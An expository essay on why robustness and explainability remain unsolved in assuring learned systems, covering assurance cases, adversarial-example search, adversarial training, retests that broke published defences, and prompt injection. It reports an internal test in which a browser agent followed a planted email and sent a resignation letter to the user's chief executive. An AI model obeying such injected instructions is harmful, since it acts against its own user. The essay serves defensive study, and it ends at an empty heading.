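# Robustness and explainability as unsolved problems in the assurance of AI systems

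## What assurance is and why learned systems strain it

Assurance is the part of engineering that gives people good grounds to rely on a system. Airlines, hospitals, power companies and the defenders of computer networks need those grounds before they put a system to work, because a failure in use can do serious harm. Engineers developed assurance methods first for machinery and later for software that programmers write line by line. These methods are poorly suited to machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from data, and two problems stand out. Engineers cannot yet show in general that a learned system is robust, meaning that it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs differ, by chance or through tampering, from those used to build and test it. They also cannot in general make it explainable, meaning that people can get true and usable reasons for its outputs.

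### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation or measurement, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, treats these concepts as central. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under that definition, people can assure only a stated claim about a system, not the system in general. An assurance case is the auditable document that sets out the argument and evidence for a claim in a stated setting. When the claim is that the system is safe, engineers call the document a safety case.

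Much of the practice comes from British industrial history, which Stroud recounts. Until the 1970s, safety law consisted of detailed rules, most of them written after accidents. A 1974 act instead set a goal and required each operator to show how it would meet it. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as was reasonably practicable. Such a scheme can admit a technology that has no rules yet, provided that its owner can make the safety case.

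Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, work through a case of a type that nuclear engineers use. A program must act whenever the plant calls on it, and the claim concerns how rarely it will fail to. In simplified form the tree looks like this:

- Claim: the program fails on no more than a stated fraction of the demands made on it.
  - The program met a long run of randomly chosen demands in succession, with no failure. (Evidence: the test report.)
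  - The tests were sound.
    - The check that judged each result right or wrong was itself sound. (Evidence: trials of the check.)
    - The test procedure was sound. (Evidence: a review of the procedure.)
    - The program under test is the one that will go into service. (Evidence: version records.)
    - Nothing else could have made the tests misleading. (Evidence: an analysis of how tests go wrong.)
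  - The statistical method that turns test results into a failure rate applies here. (Evidence: a comparison of the test conditions with the method's assumptions.)

A hurried author leaves out the line "nothing else could have made the tests misleading." The other points only suggest that the tests were sound, and adding this line makes that conclusion follow deductively. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, because anyone who doubts a conclusion must then doubt a particular line.

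They are as strict about evidence. If engineers tried out the check on the previous version of the program and it performed well, that result may be weak evidence for the new version. If the requirements have since changed, the engineers might well have seen the same result even if the check were unsound for the new version. One measure of the weight of evidence *e* for a claim *c* is (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)). It approaches 1 when the evidence would hardly ever appear unless the claim were true, and it falls to zero when the evidence is equally likely either way. Confidence in the top claim also falls as a tree of claims grows. If every step is deductive and the lowest claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each of the lowest claims, so six claims held at 95 per cent leave about 74 per cent at the top.

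Assurance never removes all doubt or all risk. Engineers commonly define risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Residual risk is what remains after all measures to reduce it have been taken, and someone must decide whether to accept it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, includes this judgment in the top claim of every assurance case, which is that the system will do what its owners intend, within its defined scope, "without introducing unacceptable risks". A learned system can therefore make some mistakes and still be assured. Assurance becomes difficult when nobody can say how much risk remains, or on what grounds.

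### Four grounds for trusting ordinary software

Trust in critical software has traditionally rested on four things. A specification states the right behaviour for every input or sequence of inputs. Engineers can trace the design to the specification, following each requirement to a component, then to lines of code and a test. They understand the parts well enough to predict what each will do and what a change to it would affect. Finally, testing confirms that the software behaves as they already have reason to expect.

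This scheme rests on the premise that software failures are systematic, as Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains. A program fails because somebody put a fault into it, not because it wears out as a pump does, and a careful process can prevent faults or find and remove them.

Testing plays a smaller part in assurance than outsiders tend to suppose. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) borrows a Bayesian analogy from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which rigorous engineering builds a strong prior belief that the system is safe, and testing then confirms or refutes it. For example, if a routine opens a valve when the pressure exceeds ten bar, a tester who has read the comparison in the code can try a few pressures on either side of ten and stop, because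 she knows from the code that nothing odd happens at the pressures she skips, such as those between three and four.

Conventional engineering has a strong safety record. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, or about one in nine million. That figure reflects whole aircraft, including their crews and backup systems, so software assurance is only partly responsible for it.

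Most software falls far short of this standard. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, observes that developers usually work until the result is good enough for the task, and that much of what a client wants never reaches a written requirement. She also notes that engineers validate data less often than code, a weakness that matters a great deal for machine learning. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, which caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems and damage estimated at more than $5 billion. The company had validated its code months earlier, but the flaw was in data.

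### How training produces a model

A hypothetical company runs two systems. The first is a malware detector that scores each file arriving on employees' computers by how likely it is to be malicious, and blocks any file that scores above a threshold. A miss may let an intruder in, while a false alarm may block a program the company needs. The second is an email assistant, built on a language model, that reads a user's incoming mail, drafts replies and can send them. According to Stroud, developers make such applications by wrapping the model in software, known as scaffolding, that supplies it with data, memory and tools. This assistant's tools let it read the inbox and send email.

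The core of each system is a model, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. To build the detector, developers collect files, label each one harmful or harmless, and set the parameters to more or less arbitrary starting values. A training algorithm then repeatedly runs a batch of files through the function, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that make the average of L(f(x; θ), y) small, where x is a file, y its label, f the function and L a penalty for being wrong. The developers use some files to monitor progress during training and keep others separate for a final test.

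Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, so the text supplies its own labels. They then adjust the model with examples of good answers, or with a reward derived from people's judgements of its output. In both systems, developers usually freeze the parameters before release. If a model kept learning in service, they would have to show that every change it might undergo is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

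In either process, no one writes a rule such as "block a program that encrypts the user's documents without asking" or "do not send the salary list to a stranger". If the finished model behaves as though it followed such a rule, it does so because that behaviour lowered the error, or raised the reward, during training.

### What training does to the four grounds

The missing rules weaken the specification. "Block malicious files" states a goal but does not settle whether to block a remote-control tool that both technicians and thieves use. Adelard observes that in practice the training data become the specification, which may differ from what the developers meant. Even careful teams face this gap, because a team that could state a deterministic way to find the right output for every input could probably program the function without machine learning. For the email assistant, a single right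 output may not even exist, since two competent secretaries would answer the same letter differently. Without a full account of correct behaviour, nobody can list every way the system could fail.

Unreadable parameters undermine both the traceable design and the engineers' understanding. An engineer can print every number in the detector, but she cannot identify the ones that implement a given requirement. Nolte and colleagues note that the largest models have up to trillions of interacting parameters. Repair is also harder. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code changes a few lines and can reason about what else they affect. A team that finds that the detector misses a type of malware has to change the data or the algorithm, usually retrain the model, and repeat all its tests, because the change may alter the model's behaviour on any input. Adelard concludes that removing every error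 from such a component is effectively impossible, and that engineers do better to treat its failures as random, although in principle they are systematic. The usual methods for random failure offer limited help, since many depend on tracing a system's failure to a failed part.

Some conventional checks still work on the code that runs a learned model. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can prove that the program executing the detector's arithmetic will never crash, but it can't show whether the detector recognises malware.

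That leaves testing, but people know a model's behaviour only by sampling it. The tester of the valve could skip the pressures between three and four. Nolte and colleagues explain why this shortcut fails for a learned model. A large enough network can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs because it is highly nonlinear, and for the same reason a slight change of input can produce a large change of output. A detector may block two nearly identical files and pass a third that differs from both by a few bytes. Adelard infers that no feasible amount of testing can show such a component to be free of defects. The inference holds, but testers can still estimate an average failure rate, within limits that depend on how many tests they run and how closely those tests resemble real use. Shaw similarly holds that assurances about the results of generative models can only be probabilistic.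 Testing used to add to other grounds for confidence in a system, but for a learned component it has to provide most of that confidence.

### What comes from the open world

Nolte and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and several vehicle and electronics companies, argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world rather than from machine learning, because developers cannot foresee every situation that a system will meet. In their example, an automated car is passing a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop in time for a pedestrian who is about to step out from between two of them. They attribute this to a gap in the specification, which did not state that the street contains hidden areas where people may be standing. A team that wrote every rule by hand could leave the same gap. If the car uses learned models, the team must fix the specification and also add labelled hidden areas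 to the training data.

On this account, three sources of uncertainty come from learning itself. The dataset may be insufficient because of wrong labels, poorly balanced classes or thin coverage of the possible inputs. The parameters are opaque, and the outputs can be sensitive to tiny changes in input. It is useful to separate these sources from open-world uncertainty because the remedies differ. Engineers can reduce open-world uncertainty, whatever the system's internal design, by studying the environment, recording their assumptions about it and watching in the field for signs that an assumption has failed. These measures do not make the parameters easier to interpret, and they never remove open-world uncertainty altogether, so some residual risk remains even with flawless code.

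The paper states a position and illustrates it with a hypothetical case, so it supports the distinction but does not measure how much each kind of uncertainty contributes to the difficulty. The comparison with hand-written software is also partly hypothetical, because teams turn to learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. Those tend to be the tasks with the most open-ended environments, so the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together, and each makes the other worse.

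Both constructed systems must handle inputs their developers have not seen. Criminals write new programs after the detector's developers have collected their files. An older scanner, which compares files with a list of known patterns, would miss many of these too, and small edits can get a program past either tool. But an analyst can read the scanner's patterns and work out which edits will matter, whereas with the learned detector she has to try them. The email assistant receives whatever strangers choose to write. A plain auto-reply that tells correspondents someone is on holiday does too, but its author knows every sentence it could send.

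## What is listed as unsolved, and how an open problem differs from a temporary gap

Security specialists, safety engineers and machine-learning researchers have all listed what they cannot yet do with learned systems, and every list discussed here includes robustness. One list comes from the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a reference work of more than a thousand pages on protecting computer systems. The British government has funded CyBOK since 2017. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses it to describe what its certified degrees teach, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK)*.

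CyBOK's main chapters, called Knowledge Areas, record what specialists broadly agree on. Rashid, in *Foundations and Resources for the Community*, explains that they concentrate on established foundations and leave out emerging topics. CyBOK therefore covers AI in two shorter supplements, both from July 2023. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, cover attacks on learned systems and defences against them. Rhode (2023), in *AI for Security*, advises people who build or buy security tools that contain AI.

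The first supplement is a Knowledge Guide, a format for topics that Cavallaro and de Cristofaro describe as "still developing broadly agreed foundations". The second is a Topic Guide, which draws on several Knowledge Areas and relies more on practitioners' experience. CyBOK expects every Knowledge Guide to set out open research problems, so including them doesn't suggest that the field is in unusual trouble.

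CyBOK appears not to have revised either guide. CyBOK's *Review and update process of Knowledge Guides (KGs) and Topic Guides (TGs)*, dated February 2026, requires a new version number for any change, however small, and the citation records for Cavallaro and De Cristofaro and for Rhode both still give version 1.0.0. In an earlier statement of the rules, CyBOK warned that substantial changes to guides might wait a long time because Knowledge Areas usually come first. The guides' age matters more for some systems than for others. Both guides deal mostly with models that classify things, such as the malware detector, and offer much less to a company judging an email assistant.

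### What the two guides call open

Near the end of the Knowledge Guide, Cavallaro and De Cristofaro write that detecting adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs "remains an open problem". An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. An out-of-distribution input differs markedly from the training data, possibly by accident. If the company could recognise both, it could send such files to an analyst instead of relying on the detector's score.

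Neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on both sorts of input, so a low confidence score is not a reliable alarm. A separate alarm is vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and will look for files that fool both the detector and the alarm. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro add that researchers do not understand well how the representation of the data affects robustness or explainability. For the detector, the representation is the choice of which properties of a file to turn into numbers.

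They leave explainability to future extensions of the guide. An early outline was broader. In *New resources*, Martin listed transparency, testing and accountability under the planned heading on defences. Explainability is missing from the finished list because the authors narrowed their scope, so its absence does not mean that the problem is solved.

Rhode names three open research areas: lack of transparency, robustness to concept drift, and the security of AI systems themselves. She leaves the last to the other guide. Concept drift is a difference that develops over time between the data a model was built on and the data it processes in use. Malware drifts quickly because its authors respond to detection, and defenders find thousands of new samples every day.

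Rhode also reports that researchers have no widely agreed quantitative definition of robustness. This is a more basic problem than a poor test result. If a vendor promises a "robust" detector, the promise has no definite meaning until someone specifies which input changes count and how much loss of accuracy is tolerable. Rhode considers privacy the easiest of the common legal requirements to demonstrate, because it can be defined mathematically.

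She writes that many explainability techniques and products exist but that the field is still maturing. She cites researchers who hold that existing methods cannot explain neural networks because the networks are too complex, and who advise using simpler models, such as decision trees, where explanation matters most. She concludes that legislators were drafting requirements for robustness and explanation while the methods for complying with them were based on immature research.

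Neither guide claims that robustness or explainability is unattainable. Rhode says bias in models is impossible to eliminate entirely, but bias is a different property, and she offers the claim as a practical warning, without proof.

### Other lists, and what they mean by robustness

Safety engineers identify similar problems. Nolte and colleagues reviewed a selection of publications on assuring AI-based systems and found three themes in all of them: the black-box nature of the models, robustness and explainability. They treat these themes as connected because when a model's parameters are unreadable, its outputs are also unexplained.

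However, they use "robustness" to mean consistent output when the input varies slightly. Rhode is concerned with new threats, and Cavallaro and De Cristofaro mostly with deliberate attack. The malware detector could meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, it might give the same result when a few irrelevant bytes change, but miss next year's malware or a file that an attacker has spent a week adjusting. The lists therefore agree less than their shared use of the word suggests.

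Nolte and colleagues also report the problem of relating a model's test scores to the safety of the whole system, which the security guides barely discuss. If a car's vision model misses a pedestrian in 2 per cent of images, the danger depends on whether it misses the same person in ten successive images, how fast the car is going and what its other sensors detect. The vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to trace the connection between system-level safety and the model, but gives no specific method.

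The machine-learning researchers Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, two years before the CyBOK guides. It sorts the problems into robustness, monitoring for hazards, alignment (getting models to pursue what people intend) and systemic safety (addressing hazards in a model's surroundings). Explainability has no heading of its own. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attacks and their mitigation, so it too bears more directly on robustness than on explainability.

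If a problem appears on several lists over several years, specialists still consider it unsolved, but its inclusion shows little about what solving it would take. The lists include both problems that need more money and time and problems that need a new idea. A company deciding whether to wait for a better detector needs to know which kind it faces.

### Gap, open problem, impossibility

We use three terms to distinguish the cases. Each term describes a required result, such as "the detector misses no more than one malicious file in 10,000", and never a technology as a whole.

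- A **temporary gap** is a shortfall that known methods will close given more data, computing power or engineering.
- An **open problem** is a shortfall for which no known method, however far extended, has been shown to reach the required result.
- A **proven impossibility** is a result that no method can reach, known or unknown, as long as the assumptions of a theorem hold.

An open problem is one with no known solution on a given date, and it may be solved a month later. Someone who calls it a temporary gap is predicting that it will be solved, and may be wrong. Changing the required result can also move a problem from one category to another.

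Privacy research has an old goal that no useful model can achieve. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe this goal, the Dalenius desideratum, under which a model should reveal no more about the input it is applied to than people would have known anyway. Suppose a hospital's model uncovers a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone who knows of the link and sees the trait in a neighbour learns something about her genes, even if her records were never in the hospital's data. The only sure way to prevent this is to have a model from which nobody can learn anything.

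Researchers responded by asking for less. Differential privacy, the goal they adopted, limits what follows from one person's presence in the data. Let *A* be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as training with added noise, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

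When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely. The neighbour's genes may still become easier to guess, but her risk is almost the same whether or not she takes part. Engineers can prove this weaker claim about a real system. But Cavallaro and De Cristofaro report that it is unclear what ε means in practice or how anyone should set it, so part of the difficulty is now choosing ε rather than the mathematics.

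### Evidence for telling them apart

The first test is whether the shortfall shrinks with scale, meaning as developers use more parameters, data, training compute or computing time per answer. A shortfall that shrinks steadily may be a temporary gap, but the rate also matters. Suppose that the detector's miss rate halves with every tenfold increase in training data and now stands at 2 per cent. To meet a requirement of less than one in 10,000, the developers would need eight more tenfold increases, or a hundred million times as much data, which is impractical. The average miss rate can also fall while the model still fails on a few inputs, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

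The record of attempted fixes is a second source of evidence. Its weight depends on how many capable people have tried, how hard they tried, and whether their attempts failed for a common reason. Adversarial training, for instance, adds adversarial examples to the training data. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro note that the protection is generally limited to the kinds of alteration used in training, and that it often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. These recurring reasons for failure are more informative than one disappointing trial. However, a record of failed attempts can't rule out that a new idea will work, and we can learn little from it about a problem that few people have seriously worked on.

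Theorems can settle a question permanently, but only within their assumptions. Some theorems are favourable, such as those used in certified robustness, which prove that a model's output cannot change within a stated range of input changes. For small changes to a picture, that range may be close to what the user needs. But an attacker who writes malware may rewrite half the file, provided that it still runs and does harm, and a proof about small numerical changes does not cover that file. Similarly, a proof of impossibility might concern a stricter requirement than the company has.

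### Two tests of the distinction

A mathematics benchmark shows how easily people could mistake a temporary gap for an open problem. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

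The two scores come from different sets of problems. The first set had 50. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the collection, which left 43 in Tier 4 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The correction can't account for most of the rise. If errors were about as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, a perfect solver should still have scored well over half on the original set, so the score of 5 per cent reflected a real shortfall in the models.

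As far as outsiders can tell, developers closed the gap largely by scaling methods they already had. In July 2025, an observer who had only the low score might well have called the problem open. There was little other evidence for that view, since the test was new, there was no long record of failed attempts at it, and no theorem ruled out a solution. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a problem will last.

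But the case does not carry over directly to robustness. Tier 4 has a fixed set of questions with definite answers, while a malware author studies how a particular model fails and rewrites the malware accordingly. Whether scale also helps against such attackers is a separate empirical question, with its own evidence.

Buffer overflows provide a contrasting test of the distinction, because their long record of partial fixes was misleading. A program might set aside 100 bytes of memory for a name. If it then copies in 300 bytes without checking the length, the extra bytes overwrite adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully may take control of the program. Languages such as C leave the check to the programmer. For decades, defenders trained programmers, searched code for missing checks, and added protections that made overflows harder to exploit. Each measure helped, but attackers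 found ways around many of them.

Despite that record, the problem could be solved, because a language can make the check automatic. In Java, or in the ordinary "safe" part of Rust, a program that tries to write past the end of an array stops with an error instead of overwriting adjacent memory. Mistakes remain possible in the language's own machinery and in code that switches the protection off, and rewriting old programs is expensive. For new code, though, this change of design removes nearly the whole class of fault. Automatic checking was available long before most of the industry adopted it, so the problem lasted only where people insisted on keeping the old design.

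The remedy depends on an exact rule. Everyone agrees on what counts as past the end of an array, and a computer can check for it by comparing the position of a write with the array's length. The malware detector has no such rule for "malicious". Where engineers can state an exact limit, such as which addresses the email assistant may send messages to, ordinary code can enforce it, even though the model itself becomes no more predictable.

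## Robustness against a deliberate attacker

An attacker can choose which malicious file to send and needs only one that the detector misses, so the detector's average miss rate is a poor measure of his chances. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how attackers search for inputs that a model gets wrong, at first mostly with models that classify pictures.

### How an attacker searches for an error

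Cavallaro and De Cristofaro write the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ
subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The original input, x, is a list of n numbers. For a black-and-white picture, these could be the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The perturbation, δ, is a list of changes, one for each number in x. C is the classifier, and C(x) is the class it assigns to x. The first condition requires the classifier to assign a different class to the changed input. The second keeps every number within its legal range. For example, no pixel can be brighter than white.

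The attacker tries to make ‖δ‖ₚ, the size of the change, as small as possible, and p determines how to measure it. When p is infinity, the size is the largest change to any single number. When p is 2, it is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

This formula doesn't include the correct answer and relies instead on the change being small. If the change is too slight for a person to notice, a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a classifier that labelled it correctly before the change and gives a different label afterwards must be wrong.

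Attackers can search for inputs that cause errors by using the same calculus that developers use in training. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes how the error responds to each number in the input (the gradient), and adjusts the input to increase the error. Computing the gradient directly requires a copy of the model (white-box access). An attacker without a copy can submit inputs and learn from the outputs, or train a substitute model and attack that.

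### Why tiny changes add up

A hypothetical classifier shows how individually trivial changes can together reverse a decision. It multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds the products, and assigns one class if the total is above zero and another if it is below. The inputs are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and for simplicity they have no upper or lower limit. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

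Each product then has a standard deviation of 0.005. Because the inputs are independent, many of their contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √10,000, or 0.5. Most ordinary scores fall between −1 and 1.

Now an attacker moves every input value by 0.02, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each product rises by 0.0002, but all 10,000 rise together, so the score rises by 2. That is four times the usual spread of the scores, although each input value has moved by only 4 per cent of its standard deviation. By pushing the score up or down as needed, the attacker can change the class of nearly any input, because fewer than one in 10,000 has a score more than 2 away from zero.

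Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. A tester who tried only random noise would conclude that the classifier was very stable.

If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε, and each input has standard deviation σ, the largest possible shift in the score is ε√n ÷ σ times its usual spread. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same attack would move the score by less than half its usual spread. Pictures are vulnerable partly because they contain so many numbers. A colour photograph only 100 pixels square has 30,000.

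Very close to any given input, a neural network's output changes almost linearly, with the gradient in place of the weights. The example shows how an error can arise without any single input looking suspicious. It does not prove that every network is this fragile, since real inputs are not independent and a network's gradient changes from one point to another.

### Why "small" is the wrong measure for files and text

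Before the malware detector examines a file, software converts the file into numerical features, such as whether it asks the operating system for a list of running programs. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro distinguish the feature space, which contains these numbers, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. The two spaces differ greatly for programs, but they nearly coincide for pictures because the features are derived from the pixels themselves.

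An attacker might discover that changing five features would make the detector pass his file. He still needs a working program that has the changed features and does harm, and there may be no such program. If one of the five features indicates that the file encrypts documents, for example, changing it could mean removing the encryption that ransomware depends on. He usually cannot convert features back into a file, and any edit that keeps the program working may change other features too. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro call these additional changes side-effect features, and they call an attack realisable if it produces a real object that works.

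These constraints make the attacker's work harder, but he can make larger changes than he could to a picture, because nobody will compare his file with the original. He could double the length of the program with harmless material, which is an enormous change by any of the usual measures, and the program would still do the same damage.

Distance is also a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. "Please pay this invoice" and "Please do not pay this invoice" differ by only two words but have opposite meanings, while two letters with hardly a phrase in common can contain the same request. Even with images, attackers do not always need to hide the change. Researchers have misled vision systems by putting clearly visible printed patches on road signs.

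Engineers may be able to prove that a malware detector is robust to small changes in a file, but that claim leaves out most of what a malware author would do. The claim that the detector catches every altered version that still does harm covers the right files, but nobody can list those files or state a simple test to identify them.

### Training against attacks

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro express it as a min-max problem:

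min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part of the formula finds the change δ, from the set S of allowed changes, that makes the penalty L largest for a training example x with correct label y. E averages these worst penalties over the training data, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to make that average as small as possible.

Developers usually cannot find the true worst change, so they run an attack for a limited number of steps and train on the result. If the attack takes ten steps and each needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. If the attack often misses errors, the model never trains on them, and a stronger attacker will find them later.

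Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined a model trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. A standard network classified 95 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3 per cent of its range, the adversarially trained model classified 47 per cent correctly, while an undefended network would get almost none right. This is an improvement, but a detector that is wrong more than half the time under attack would be hard to rely on.

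Athalye and colleagues noted that researchers had found adversarial training difficult on much larger image datasets, and that training against one measure of distance gave only limited protection under others. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the method still holds up in tests but has the same two limitations, along with the known loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The next section discusses theorems that bear on whether that loss is avoidable.

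Developers of malware detectors also choose between training on altered features and training on altered programs. Altered features are easy to produce but may not correspond to any real program, while altered programs are realistic but slow to make. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro report that researchers have not settled which works better.

### The record of retested defences

Most defences look strong when they first appear. Their designers test them, but to test them properly they must attack their own work as hard as a determined attacker would. A static test, which replays known attacks, is much easier to run than an adaptive test, which requires someone to study the defence and design an attack for it.

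Athalye and colleagues retested nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with white-box access, but none came with a mathematical proof. The researchers kept to the limits each defence's designers had set, such as the maximum size of a change. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the errors remained but the defence had made the gradient useless for finding them, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. By estimating the missing information in other ways, the researchers defeated six of these defences completely and one partly. The two defences that withstood the retest both used forms of adversarial training.

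They also described signs that a test is broken. One is an attack that fails even when the attacker may change a picture without limit. Such an attacker can replace the picture altogether, so he should always succeed. If he doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its low success rate is no evidence for the defence. An assurance reviewer can ask for this check without knowing how the defence works.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences accepted at major conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. They circumvented all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model with no effective defence.

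Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack tailored to an older defence without tailoring it to their own. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. This is a problem for assurance, because a company cannot simply buy a standard test and run it.

The same pattern recurred with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To attack the defences, they used gradients, reinforcement learning (in which a second model learns from its successes to write better attacks), and an evolutionary search that keeps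 and varies the most promising texts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Adds instructions, or marks which text to trust | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
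| Filtering (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | Uses a separate model to screen text | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a test that the attacker supposedly does not know | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% with knowledge of its design |

The results had been very different in static tests, where Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard collection and MetaSecAlign's designers reported 2 per cent. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they do not rank the defences. They also assume an attacker with ample computing power and, against the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively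 found a successful attack in every case.

The three retests are not fully independent. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three, and in two of them the researchers chose which defences to attack. However, Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of every defence they had studied, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

A more important limit is that breaking one defence doesn't show that another won't work. It shows that the original test was too weak, which removes the evidence for that defence. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken. Even so, the defences failed for the same reason across seven years and two quite different kinds of model. Their designers had tested them against weaker attackers than the ones who came later. No known method has been shown to give a large model strong robustness against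 the full range of realistic attacks, so robustness is an open problem in the sense defined earlier.

### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

The email assistant reads its developer's instructions, its user's request and the incoming mail as one sequence of text. An attacker can therefore send an email containing text that the model follows as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The attack requires no mathematics and no login to the assistant.

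eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI produced such a failure in an internal test of its Atlas browser's agent. An automated attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but when the agent went through the inbox, it followed the email's hidden instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

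Security specialists may recognise an older problem here, SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in SQL. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name, the visitor can type part of a command instead, and the database will carry it out. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

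*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because the fix for SQL injection has no counterpart in a language model. A database handles commands and data by different mechanisms, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give priority to its instructions, but these measures only shift the model's predictions and can't enforce the separation. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

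David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special powers. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to treat the confusion they cannot prevent as a residual risk. If they cannot tolerate that risk, they may have chosen the wrong use for the technology.

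He explains why the obvious fix is unavailable but does not prove that no fix exists. He is writing about current models, and claims only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, gives a similar diagnosis in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), though he works for a company that sells AI security.

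Even a perfect boundary would not fully protect the email assistant, because its user wants it to act on some of what other people write. If a client asks to move a meeting to Thursday, the assistant should check the calendar and draft a reply, but if the same client asks for the salary list, it should refuse. Both requests arrive as data, and no label on the text can determine which one the user would want carried out. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues found exploited this ambiguity by presenting the harmful action as a routine step in the user's own task. Engineers can instead limit what the assistant can do, using designs described in a later section.

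### What developers report

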